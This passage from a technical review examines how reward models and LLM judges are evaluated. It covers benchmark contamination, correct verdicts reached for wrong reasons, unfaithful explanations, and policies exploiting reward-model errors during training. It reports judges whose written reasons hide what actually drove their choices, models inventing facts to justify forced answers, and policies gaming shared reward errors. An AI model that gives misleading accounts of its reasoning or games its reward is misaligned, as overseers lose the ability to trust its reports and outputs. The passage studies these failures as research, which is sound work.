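Here the errors do cancel, but only across the items in an average, as the judges' harsh and lenient verdicts do in RUMBA. Breaking the average down by type of bias is therefore enough to reveal the cancellation.

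#### Did benchmark rank predict bias?

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* also compares RewardBench scores with social behaviour in 24 models. Higher-ranked models were much better at picking safe and morally acceptable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.80. They were also more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender stereotypes, the correlation was −0.37, which could be chance. It was −0.09 on WinoGender, a separate test that swaps "he", "she" and "they" in otherwise identical sentences.

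Even the positive results may have little to do with the benchmark. The correlations for race and religion disappear among models from the same base-model family, so a model's family seems to predict these biases better than its benchmark rank does. Also, 11 of the 24 models are language models trained directly on preferences, not dedicated reward models. Among the other 13, the correlation with safe and moral answers falls to 0.48 and is no longer statistically significant, while those for race and religion rise to about 0.7.

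Two tests of the same bias can also disagree. Of the five models, ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, but it looked almost unbiased on WinoGender. However, its WinoGender scores for different pronouns are so close that numerical noise can change which pronoun scores highest, which makes the even split between pronouns weak evidence of fairness.

InternLM2-7B was the best of the five models at avoiding stereotypes, but part of its result may come from a shortcut. When it had to choose between a stereotypical sentence that fit the context and an irrelevant one, it picked the irrelevant one 56% of the time. The other four models picked the relevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text to the prompt, InternLM2-7B preferred relevant sentences, as the other models did, and its preference for anti-stereotypical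 sentences fell from 59% to 45%.

A prompt can also make a good model score poorly. On one set of everyday moral questions, INF-ORM-70B scored 39% with the original prompt and 99.6% with one that described the task. A low score on a new benchmark therefore needs as much checking as a high one.

### Had the models seen the test questions?

Contamination is the simplest form of overfitting, and it has affected reward models. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that the RewardBench team warned its developers that some training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. A script flagged 5,402 prompts in the original dataset and 445 in a cleaned version. The developers note that other preference datasets have the same problem.

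Liu and colleagues then retrained their models on the cleaned data. The 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27-billion-parameter model's rose from 93.8% to 94.3%, so the overlap had apparently not inflated these scores by much. Other scores changed more, and the smaller model's RM-Bench score fell from 71.8% to 64.7%. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be random.

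Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, studied the question on a larger scale, though not for reward models. They compared the accuracy of 47 public language models on the original questions from four benchmarks with their accuracy on paraphrases. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

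The method was first tested on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. These models scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the original wording than on paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder than the originals. Models trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such advantage.

The public models ranked almost identically on the two versions, with a rank correlation of 0.997, and none moved more than three places. Only 3 of the 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed clear signs that the model had benefited more than its peers. In a simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half the questions. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination raises all models' scores roughly equally and so preserves their ranking.

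This could well hold for reward models. Many of the leading ones share data and base models, so they have probably seen much the same test material. Also, cleaning the Skywork data changed RewardBench scores by only about half a point.

There are also reasons for doubt. Reward models often learn from fairly small preference datasets, and one version of the same dataset had twelve times as many flagged prompts as another. Rewording also changed the models' ranking much more. The scalar model with the highest accuracy on the original RewardBench text lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes in reWordBench. InternLM2-20B went from 3 points behind the smaller Skywork model to 5 points ahead under plain paraphrasing. Harder paraphrases alone wouldn't explain this reversal, because they should affect both models. Still, the models may differ in how well they handle unfamiliar wording rather than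 in what they have memorised.

Xiao and Cheng's correction is relevant here too. On one benchmark, paraphrasing lowered the scores of even uncontaminated models by about 21 points, because the new versions were harder. Wu and colleagues had no uncontaminated reward model to compare with, so their drop of 8 to 16 points can't be read as a measure of overfitting.

Even a stable ranking would show only which model is better. Xiao and Cheng's method can't detect contamination that affects every model equally, and a ranking similarly can't reveal cancelling errors that a whole family of models has inherited.

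## Do reward models reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons?

Benchmark scores count correct verdicts regardless of the reasons behind them. Generative reward models write out their reasons, so researchers can check whether a correct verdict has a correct reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation and feels terrible about it. One answer is sympathetic and offers advice in bullet points, and the other is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. A judge that prefers the first answer because bullet points are easier to scan makes the right choice for a poor reason.

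Lai and colleagues use the term "spurious correctness" for a correct verdict supported by reasons that don't match the reference reasons. The term covers much more than compensating errors. But if a judge's errors often cancel, many of its correct verdicts should come with wrong reasons, so the rate of spurious correctness is worth checking.

### Grading the reasons

Lai and colleagues added a reference reason to every pair in three benchmarks: HelpSteer3 (human preferences with written comments), RewardBench 2 without its ties domain, and the human-preference half of PPE. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reasons. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' comments into one explanation, with instructions to treat their findings as true. The other two benchmarks have only labels, so Gemini 3 Pro received both answers and the correct verdict, and explained why the winner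 was better.

Gemini 3 Pro also graded the judges' reasons. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference, checked whether the judge had explicitly named them, and returned a pass or a fail. A judge fails if it cites poor tone when the reference cites a calculation error, or if it says only that one answer is more detailed.

Let $\hat{l}_i$ be the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $l_i$ the label, and $v_i = 1$ if the reasons pass. Over $N$ pairs, the two new measures are

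$$\text{spurious correctness} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 0]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i]}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat{l}_i = l_i \text{ and } v_i = 1]$$

Spurious correctness is a share of the correct verdicts, and fidelity is a share of all pairs, so fidelity equals label accuracy multiplied by one minus spurious correctness. For example, the language model Qwen3-14B has 74.1% label accuracy and 40.0% spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, so its fidelity is 74.1% × 0.6, or about 44.5%.

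The table gives results for 13 of the judges, most of them leading models from 2025. "With thinking" marks a version that reasons at length before it answers. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | HelpSteer3: accuracy | Spurious | Fidelity | RewardBench 2: accuracy | Spurious | PPE preference: accuracy | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1 | 5.6 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 1.7 | 62.7 | 1.6 |
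| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 12.4 | 68.6 | 90.1 | 4.8 | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5 (with thinking) | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 92.6 | 3.4 | 64.7 | 6.9 |
| GPT-5 (chat) | 77.5 | 20.5 | 61.5 | 93.4 | 10.3 | 66.6 | 19.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (with thinking) | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 68.7 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4 | 15.7 | 66.0 | 91.6 | 9.4 | 69.2 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (with thinking) | 77.5 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 91.9 | 18.9 | 66.8 | 26.2 |
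| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 90.2 | 13.9 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.5 | 37.9 | 47.4 | 90.6 | 16.2 | 64.5 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 20.1 | 65.2 | 36.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 | 87.1 | 18.3 | 65.6 | 30.0 |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 | 84.2 | 25.0 | 64.9 | 46.5 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 | 88.5 | 36.7 | 65.1 | 62.4 |

On HelpSteer3, accuracy varies by less than 7 points across these judges, but spurious correctness ranges from 5.6% to 59.0%. The specialised reward models in the last three rows do no better than general models on this measure. Thinking usually lowers spurious correctness, but it raised the rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three benchmarks.

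### Equal accuracy, different policies

RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each benchmark. But RRM-32B has far more spurious correctness, at 59.0% on HelpSteer3 compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B as judges to train separate copies of the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B, which could not have been predicted from the benchmarks.

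The result is striking, but it comes from only one pair of judges. RRM-32B is more than twice the size of Qwen3-14B and was trained differently, so a weakness other than faulty reasoning could have caused the collapse.

### What happens when only the verdict counts

A better comparison starts from the same model and changes only the training reward. Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as judges with reinforcement learning, in two versions. The verdict-only judge earned a reward of 1 for every correct verdict. The R-Align judge earned it only if its reasons also passed. (Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive for this, so gpt-oss-120b graded the reasons during training.)

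Each judge then provided the reward for training a separate Qwen3-8B policy on prompts from real chatbot users. The policy gained a point when the judge preferred its answer to another model's answer and lost a point otherwise. Answers much longer than the other model's automatically lost. The last column shows the policy's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The average was 53.9 before training.

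| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Spurious correctness | Fidelity | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

Training Qwen3-14B on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%, which accuracy alone would not reveal. In the smaller model, spurious correctness fell slightly on HelpSteer3 but rose by one to two points on the other two benchmarks.

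The R-Align judges gave the best reasons and trained the best policies at both sizes. Most of the gain was in conversation. Training with the 14B R-Align judge raised the policy's score on WildBench, a set of real user requests, from 72.8 to 92.6, compared with 88.1 for the verdict-only judge. But the policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge fell from 32.0 to 26.9 on a test of instruction following, below both other 8B policies.

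### Does fidelity predict how a policy turns out?

Lai and colleagues also calculated how closely each measure tracks the policy average. On HelpSteer3, the correlation was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for fidelity. The calculation appears to cover only seven judges, the six in the table above and RRM-32B. Leaving out RRM-32B changes the picture considerably:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Fidelity, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
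|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE preference | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better on all three benchmarks, but with six judges the differences could easily be due to chance. Much of the evidence against accuracy comes from the one model whose policy collapsed.

The verdict-only judges don't fit the pattern either. At 14B, verdict-only training lowered fidelity by 4.4 points, yet the policy average was 0.3 points higher than with the untrained judge. At 8B, fidelity rose by 0.9 points and the policy average was 0.5 points lower. These differences are small enough to be noise, but they are no evidence that the loss of fidelity at 14B did any harm.

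The success of the R-Align judges has more than one possible cause. They learned from explanations by Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model, which the verdict-only judges never saw. This extra information may have made the R-Align judges better at spotting flaws in general, in which case their reasons would reflect the improvement rather than cause it.

### How many of the human reasons does a judge find?

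In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team (2026) measured something similar using human-written reasons. They took 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 and had GPT-5 split the annotators' comments into three to seven short, separate criticisms per pair. A judge lists its five most important reasons before giving its verdict, and another language model matches them with the human criticisms. Each reason can match at most one criticism, so a vague remark can't earn credit more than once.

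If $R_h$ is the list of human reasons and $s_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, is how fully the judge's reason $j$ expresses human reason $i$, the score for one pair is

$$\frac{1}{|R_h|}\max_{\pi} \sum_{(i,j)\in\pi} s_{ij}$$

where $\pi$ is a one-to-one matching. The average over all pairs is the judge's rationale consistency.

In one pair of answers, the user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred answer B to answer A. They criticized A for never naming the app, using hashtags and exceeding the limit, and B for leaving out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's model o3 chose B and found three of these four faults, including A's length. The smaller o3-mini also chose B, but its reasons were B's emoji, clear labels and a heading indicating fewer than 100 characters, none of which matched the annotators' reasons.

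The same contrast appeared among the 19 language models in the benchmark. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy but differed widely in consistency. Wang, Liu and colleagues call the problem "deceptive alignment", which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide other goals. They did not test for hidden goals, so "right for the wrong reasons" describes their results better.

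Even the best models scored only about 0.4. The score measures how many of the human criticisms a judge finds, so it does not mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were wrong. A careful person working alone might also miss some of the points that several annotators raised between them.

The measurement seems fairly stable. Replacing the model that does the matching barely changed the scores ($R^2 = 0.983$), and models ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing pairs with different annotators.

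#### Rewarding the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict (1 or 0) by a score for the reasons. The score for the reasons is average precision, which is higher when the judge lists the matching reasons earlier. If people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the average precision is $(1/1 + 2/3)/4$, or about 0.42. If the judge's third and fifth reasons match instead, it is $(1/3 + 2/5)/4$, or about 0.18.

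| Training | Consistency on HelpSteer3 | Consistency on creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2505 | 0.2385 |
| Verdicts only | 0.2108 | 0.1677 |
| Verdicts and reasons | 0.3718 | 0.2526 |

Both trained judges reached the right verdict almost equally often during training, so the usual training curves would not have shown that the verdict-only judge's reasons got worse. It stopped pointing to specific evidence. Before training, 17.8% of its reasons praised one answer without comparing it with the other, and afterwards 62.0% did. For the judge rewarded for both verdicts and reasons, the figure was below 0.1%. On creative writing, though, rewarding the reasons mostly prevented a decline and improved little on the untrained model.

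Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. A judge with 30 billion parameters reached 87.1% accuracy on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.9% and 75.7% for verdict-only training. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1% on creative writing in Arena Hard v2, a set of demanding user requests, compared with 62.0% for a policy trained with the verdict-only judge. On the harder general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

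When the judge was rewarded only for its reasons, it learned to give good reasons and then reach verdicts that contradicted them. This is an early warning that a model's verdict may not follow from its written reasons.

### Finding the right differences

RightDiff, the November 2026 design that derives its criteria from the differences between two answers, builds the check into the judge's format. A judge that can see both answers while writing its criteria could invent criteria to suit an answer it already prefers. To discourage this, Chen, Huang and colleagues had a larger model write the training examples and showed it only the list of differences when it wrote the criteria. They also withheld the correct verdict until the end and discarded any example with the wrong verdict.

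Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for matching reference differences, but only when the verdict is right. The reward counts at most as many claims as there are reference differences, so the judge can't raise its score by listing every difference it can think of. Without that limit, the number of differences the judge listed per pair grew from about 3 to 8.

The HelpSteer3 results show the same pattern as those from the Qwen team and Qwen3-14B. All three judges in the table started from Qwen3-8B, and the last two continued training from the first.

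| Training | Accuracy | Reference evidence found | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 74.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Then verdicts only | 75.1% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Then verdicts and differences | 77.7% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Verdict-only training more than doubled spurious correctness while accuracy rose slightly. It also raised the RewardBench score from 84.2% to 85.4% but lowered the RM-Bench score from 73.5% to 71.8%. The drop on RM-Bench suggests the judge learned to rely more on style.

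Chen, Huang and colleagues also used the finished judge to train a policy, which won 56.4% of comparisons on the original Arena-Hard. A policy trained with an older Skywork reward model, which gives no reasons, won 55.1%. They did not train a policy with the verdict-only judge, so the experiment does not show how better reasons affect the policy.

Verdict-only training made the judges' reasons worse in three projects, though Qwen3-8B in R-Align was a partial exception. All the judges came from the Qwen family, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in other model families.

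### Are the reference reasons right?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references in R-Align, graded the judges against them, and had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge. This looks suspicious, and more so given its results on PPE. It agreed with only 62.7% of the PPE labels as a judge, but had to justify every label when it wrote the references. For about 37% of the pairs, then, it wrote a reason for a verdict that it rejected when judging. When it did agree with the label, its reasons passed 98.4% of the time, which suggests that reasons count as correct partly because they match what Gemini 3 Pro would say.

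Explaining a known verdict is also the kind of after-the-fact justification that these studies set out to catch. If an answer won its PPE vote because of its formatting, as some probably did, Gemini 3 Pro might still credit its accuracy, and a judge that correctly identified the formatting as the cause would fail. (The instructions allowed it to cite formatting, but only when it found no more important difference.)

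Lai and colleagues had people repeat the grading on 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts from HelpSteer3. Gemini 3 Pro's grades agreed well with the human grades, with an F1 score of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). This checks whether Gemini can tell that two explanations match, but not whether the reference explanation is right. The HelpSteer3 references are more trustworthy than those in the other two sets because they start from human comments.

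The ranking of judges is also more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The thinking versions of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had low spurious correctness too, so Gemini 3 Pro wasn't simply rewarding its own style. But *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques directly with human ones and reports a 26.1% rate of flawed reasons behind correct HelpSteer3 verdicts, about twice the 12.4% in R-Align. RightDiff's low figures also need care, because models from the Qwen family wrote its references, graded its training and served as the judge, and the training directly rewarded agreement with such references.

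Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, object that a valid reason can differ from the reference and that a reason similar to the reference can include false claims. Their method, DeCert, uses no reference reasons. It checks whether the judge's claims are true, cover the important differences, and are enough to justify the verdict.

For the last check, each criterion has a weight and a value between −1 (B is better) and 1 (A is better). If the judge hasn't established anything about a criterion, DeCert counts that criterion fully against the verdict. For general questions, the weights are 0.30 for correctness, 0.30 for following instructions, 0.25 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. A judge that picks A and has shown only that A is more correct gets support of $0.30 - 0.70 = -0.40$, so its reasons don't yet justify the verdict. If it has also shown that A follows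 instructions better and is more complete, the support is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$.

Training on these checks also improved the match with human reasons. On the Qwen team's benchmark, average precision rose from 0.206 to 0.262, although Sun and colleagues had used no human reasons in training. This is reassuring because two quite different ways of scoring reasons agree. DeCert still relies on language models to identify the important differences, so it may miss any that they overlook.

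### Did the stated reasons produce the verdict?

All these measures assess what a judge writes, which may not be what determined its choice. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call an explanation faithful if it reflects the features that led to the decision, and rationalised if it is persuasive but cites features that played no part. Researchers can't observe all those features directly, but they can change something irrelevant while keeping the texts the same, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the explanation gives that change as the reason.

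In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual explanations and by 16 on creative writing, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices changed by 71 points on creative writing, and its reasons there didn't mention the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual explanations but only 5% on creative writing, even though the dates affected its choices about equally on both.

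The six judges in this experiment are old, each test used only 100 pairs, and Marioriyad and colleagues asked for only a brief reason, which left little room to mention the date's influence. Explicit date labels are also rare in preference data. Still, a judge whose explanation omits the influence of a date could also omit that of length or formatting.

Tapwal and colleagues labelled each summary as the work of a language model or of a traditional program, with some labels true and some reversed. In another test, the summaries carried official-looking badges that gave no information. They found substantial rationalisation in both tests. Making the judge write down and lock its evidence before choosing markedly reduced this rationalisation.

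Swapping the order of the answers similarly tests R-Align itself. Sun and colleagues showed R-Align-8B the HelpSteer3 test pairs in both orders, and its two verdicts conflicted on 27.8% of them. No sound reason depends on which answer comes first, so something other than the stated reasons must have influenced many of those verdicts. The rate for the untrained Qwen3-8B was 32.1%, so training on reasons helped only a little. The rate for DeCert's version of Qwen3-8B was 18.6%.

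Sun and colleagues also changed an important point in one answer from each of 1,000 pairs and checked whether the judge's reasons changed too. With DeCert training, a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. Its reasons therefore depend on what the answers contain, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't establish whether those reasons produced the verdict.

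Research on language models in general gives more grounds for doubt. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers could read models' final answers from their internal activity before any written reasoning began. When the researchers altered that activity to force a wrong answer, the models sometimes invented facts to support it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding models only for correct answers improves accuracy but doesn't reliably increase the effect of the written reasoning on the answer. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports that editing a judge's internal activity can also flip its verdict.

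Fidelity could be useful even if the judge produces its reasons after the decision. A judge can't name a broken character limit unless it has detected it, so good reasons show that the judge can detect the flaws that matter, but not how much those flaws affected the verdict.

### Wrong reasons without cancelling errors

A judge can reach a correct verdict with a wrong reason without making two errors. It may have guessed or used a shortcut, such as preferring bullet points. It may also have judged well but explained its verdict badly, or found a valid reason that the reference leaves out.

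Guessing alone could explain many of the correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. Suppose a judge recognises the better answer, for the right reason, in a share $k$ of pairs and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. An accuracy of 74.1%, like Qwen3-14B's on HelpSteer3, implies that $k$ is 48.2% and that lucky guesses make up 35% of the correct verdicts. The measured spurious correctness was 40.0%. A judge guessing between two answers is right half the time, but a solver with faulty reasoning rarely reaches the right number. This difference would help explain why *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found almost no such mismatch in mathematics.

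The same calculation predicts 34% for RRM-32B, far below the measured 59.0%, so guessing can't fully explain the result. The flaws researchers have identified look more like shortcuts than errors that cancel out. All of o3-mini's stated reasons in the advertising example favoured answer B, so there were no opposing errors to cancel. One-sided praise, the flaw that grew most under verdict-only training, likewise favours one answer. RightDiff's RM-Bench score fell after verdict-only training, which also suggests a growing reliance on style.

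These measures could still miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a judge wrongly finds that A is clearer and that B is more complete, but also identifies the factual error that should decide the comparison. Because it named the decisive factor, it would pass the check and count as fully correct, although two of its three findings were wrong. RightDiff's format records a winner for each criterion, so researchers could count such pairs of errors if they had a reference verdict for every criterion. Chen, Huang and colleagues score only how well the differences and criteria match the reference, and whether the final verdict is right.

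## What happens when a policy is trained against a flawed reward model?

A benchmark tests a reward model on existing answers. During training, the policy generates the answers, and training shifts them toward higher scores. The policy can therefore drift away from the kinds of answers on which the reward model's errors cancelled out.

### How training pulls two errors apart

In the earlier worked example, only correctness matters, but the model's score is correctness + 2 × length − 2 × formatting. The errors cancel as long as longer answers have equally more formatting. Now suppose a policy trains on this score, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from its starting point. The earlier formula for the trained policy implies that, as the penalty weakens, the average of any attribute $a$ in the answers to a prompt changes at the rate

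$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[a]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}(a, r)$$

The covariance is over the answers the policy currently writes, so an attribute grows if those with more of it tend to score higher.

Suppose each attribute has a variance of 1 and correctness is unrelated to length and formatting. The table shows how fast each attribute changes, depending on how strongly length and formatting are correlated in the policy's answers.

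| Correlation of length and formatting | Correctness | Length | Formatting | Undeserved share of the rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 80% |

If the policy never writes a long answer without the matching formatting, the errors keep cancelling throughout training. If the correlation between length and formatting is 0.95, the drift is slow and might not show up in a short training run. At 0.5, most of the rise in score doesn't reflect better answers, even though the reward model still ranks every benchmark pair correctly.

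Correctness rises in all three rows because it is unrelated to length and formatting. But if the policy's long, plain answers are more often wrong, correctness can fall. For example, if correctness has a covariance of −0.6 with length minus formatting, its rate of change drops from 1 to $1 - 1.2 = -0.2$.

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect, since a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a long, plain answer.

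Training exploits a single error in the same way, so a policy that goes wrong is not by itself evidence that the reward model had errors that cancelled each other out. But errors that cancel are less likely to have shown up on a benchmark beforehand.

### Similar accuracy, different choices

The three versions of the climate model CM3 matched the present climate but disagreed about the warming of the past century. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the closest equivalent experiment with reward models. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each copy with five different seeds to get 25 reward models. They repeated this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and for three tasks: summarising Reddit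 posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without factual errors.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on new pairs from the same source as the training data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant replies (standard deviation 0.6 points). But at every size, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time when choosing the best of 16 answers on these tasks.

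Disagreement of this kind isn't always a sign of error, because several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. Any reward model with random errors will also tend to overrate the answer it scores highest. But a model's top-scoring answers scored much lower with models from other pretraining runs than with models from the same run, so pretraining leaves systematic differences that fine-tuning on the same preferences doesn't remove. Larger models had the same problem. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, the reward models also agreed less about the trained policies' answers than about the original policy's, especially when the penalty for drifting from the original policy was weak.

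The parallel with CM3 is limited. Golaz and colleagues built the compensation into CM3 themselves, whereas Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the random seed and did not measure each model's errors by attribute. Their experiment demonstrates underspecification, but each model could be relying on its own shortcuts without any of its errors cancelling.

### Averaging leaves the shared errors

One remedy is to average the scores of several reward models. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero. They then tested best-of-n selection on the Reddit task with the largest models. Answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%,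 and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%.

Averaging the scores of several reward models offsets only the errors that differ between them, but it is safer than relying on errors in different attributes to cancel. If two models compute scores as weighted sums, and one gives length too much weight while the other gives it too little by the same amount, their average has no length error on any answer.

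Eisenstein and colleagues compared trained policies' answers with the preference data and found several errors that the reward models shared. About 8% of the assistant replies in the data were lists, with roughly the same share among preferred and rejected replies. After training on the average of five reward models, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch of text they had in common with the original post. The policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

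The original test data could hardly have revealed the preference for lists, even without a second error to hide it, because so few replies contained lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that averaging reward models fails in such cases because the policy produces answers far from the training data, where all the models make the same mistake.

In some runs, the larger reward model's scores fell while the policy's own reward kept rising, which is clear evidence of exploitation. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with averages of reward models from different pretraining runs. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, detected more of these failures than the larger reward model did, so a judge trained on the same preferences can miss some of them. But the reward models were small by today's standards, and the SMORM experiments found no clear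 exploitation even of a plain reward model with 7 billion parameters.

### Ten scores from one network

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, made a similar comparison with ten reward models trained on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. On RewardBench, the variance of the ten scores for a single answer averaged more than 4, or a typical standard deviation of about 2 points. The score gap between the better and worse answers also varied widely across models, so their scores differed by more than a constant offset.

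This is a weaker test than the one with 25 models. The ten reward models were separate final layers, with 20,480 adjustable parameters in total, on a single Gemma model with 2 billion parameters that had been partly trained and then frozen. Banerjee and colleagues do not report each reward model's accuracy. Some of the variation in the leads could come from models that use a wider range of scores but rank the answers in the same order.

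They also trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the average of the ten scores. FsfairX, a larger reward model, served as the true reward. By its scores, 29% of the trained policies were worse than the starting policy. When the training penalised drift from the starting policy more heavily wherever the ten scores disagreed, 5% were worse, and average quality stayed about the same.

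All 80 runs used the same average, so the 29% reflects chance in policy training more than the choice of reward model. A penalty for disagreement among the ten models can't prevent the policy from exploiting an error they all share. FsfairX itself tends to score long answers higher, so some policies that it rated as improved may only have become wordier.

### Better reward models, similar policies

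If benchmark scores measured accurate judgement, reward models with higher scores might be expected to train better policies. Malik and colleagues tested this with 17 reward models and a single starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2 that had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. They measured each trained policy by its average score on nine tests. The starting policy averaged 54.1.

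They also used the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from the starting policy, on a somewhat different set of tests. The table groups the 17 models by base model and training data.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight from the Tulu family | 55.5–68.5 | 51.2–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| A ninth from the Tulu family | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
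| Three from the Tulu family, trained on reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained only on Skywork data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The eight reward models in the first row differed by up to 13 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them differed by at most 1.2 points. The correlation between the reward models' benchmark scores and the policies' scores was −0.22, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained the best policy.

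This could mean that the higher benchmark scores came partly from errors that happened to cancel. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy had little more to gain from the preference data, however good the reward model was. Ai2 had also trained a version of Tulu directly on the same data, without a reward model, and it scored 60.3.

Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each policy's training. A policy that improved at first and later exploited a flaw would look as good as one that kept improving, so these results could fail to show that errors stopped cancelling out late in training.

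RewardBench 2 was still useful for avoiding bad reward models, and it predicted best-of-16 results well (a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models). Best-of-16 selection leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy has much less opportunity to find answers the reward model overrates.

### When the reward model has a different base

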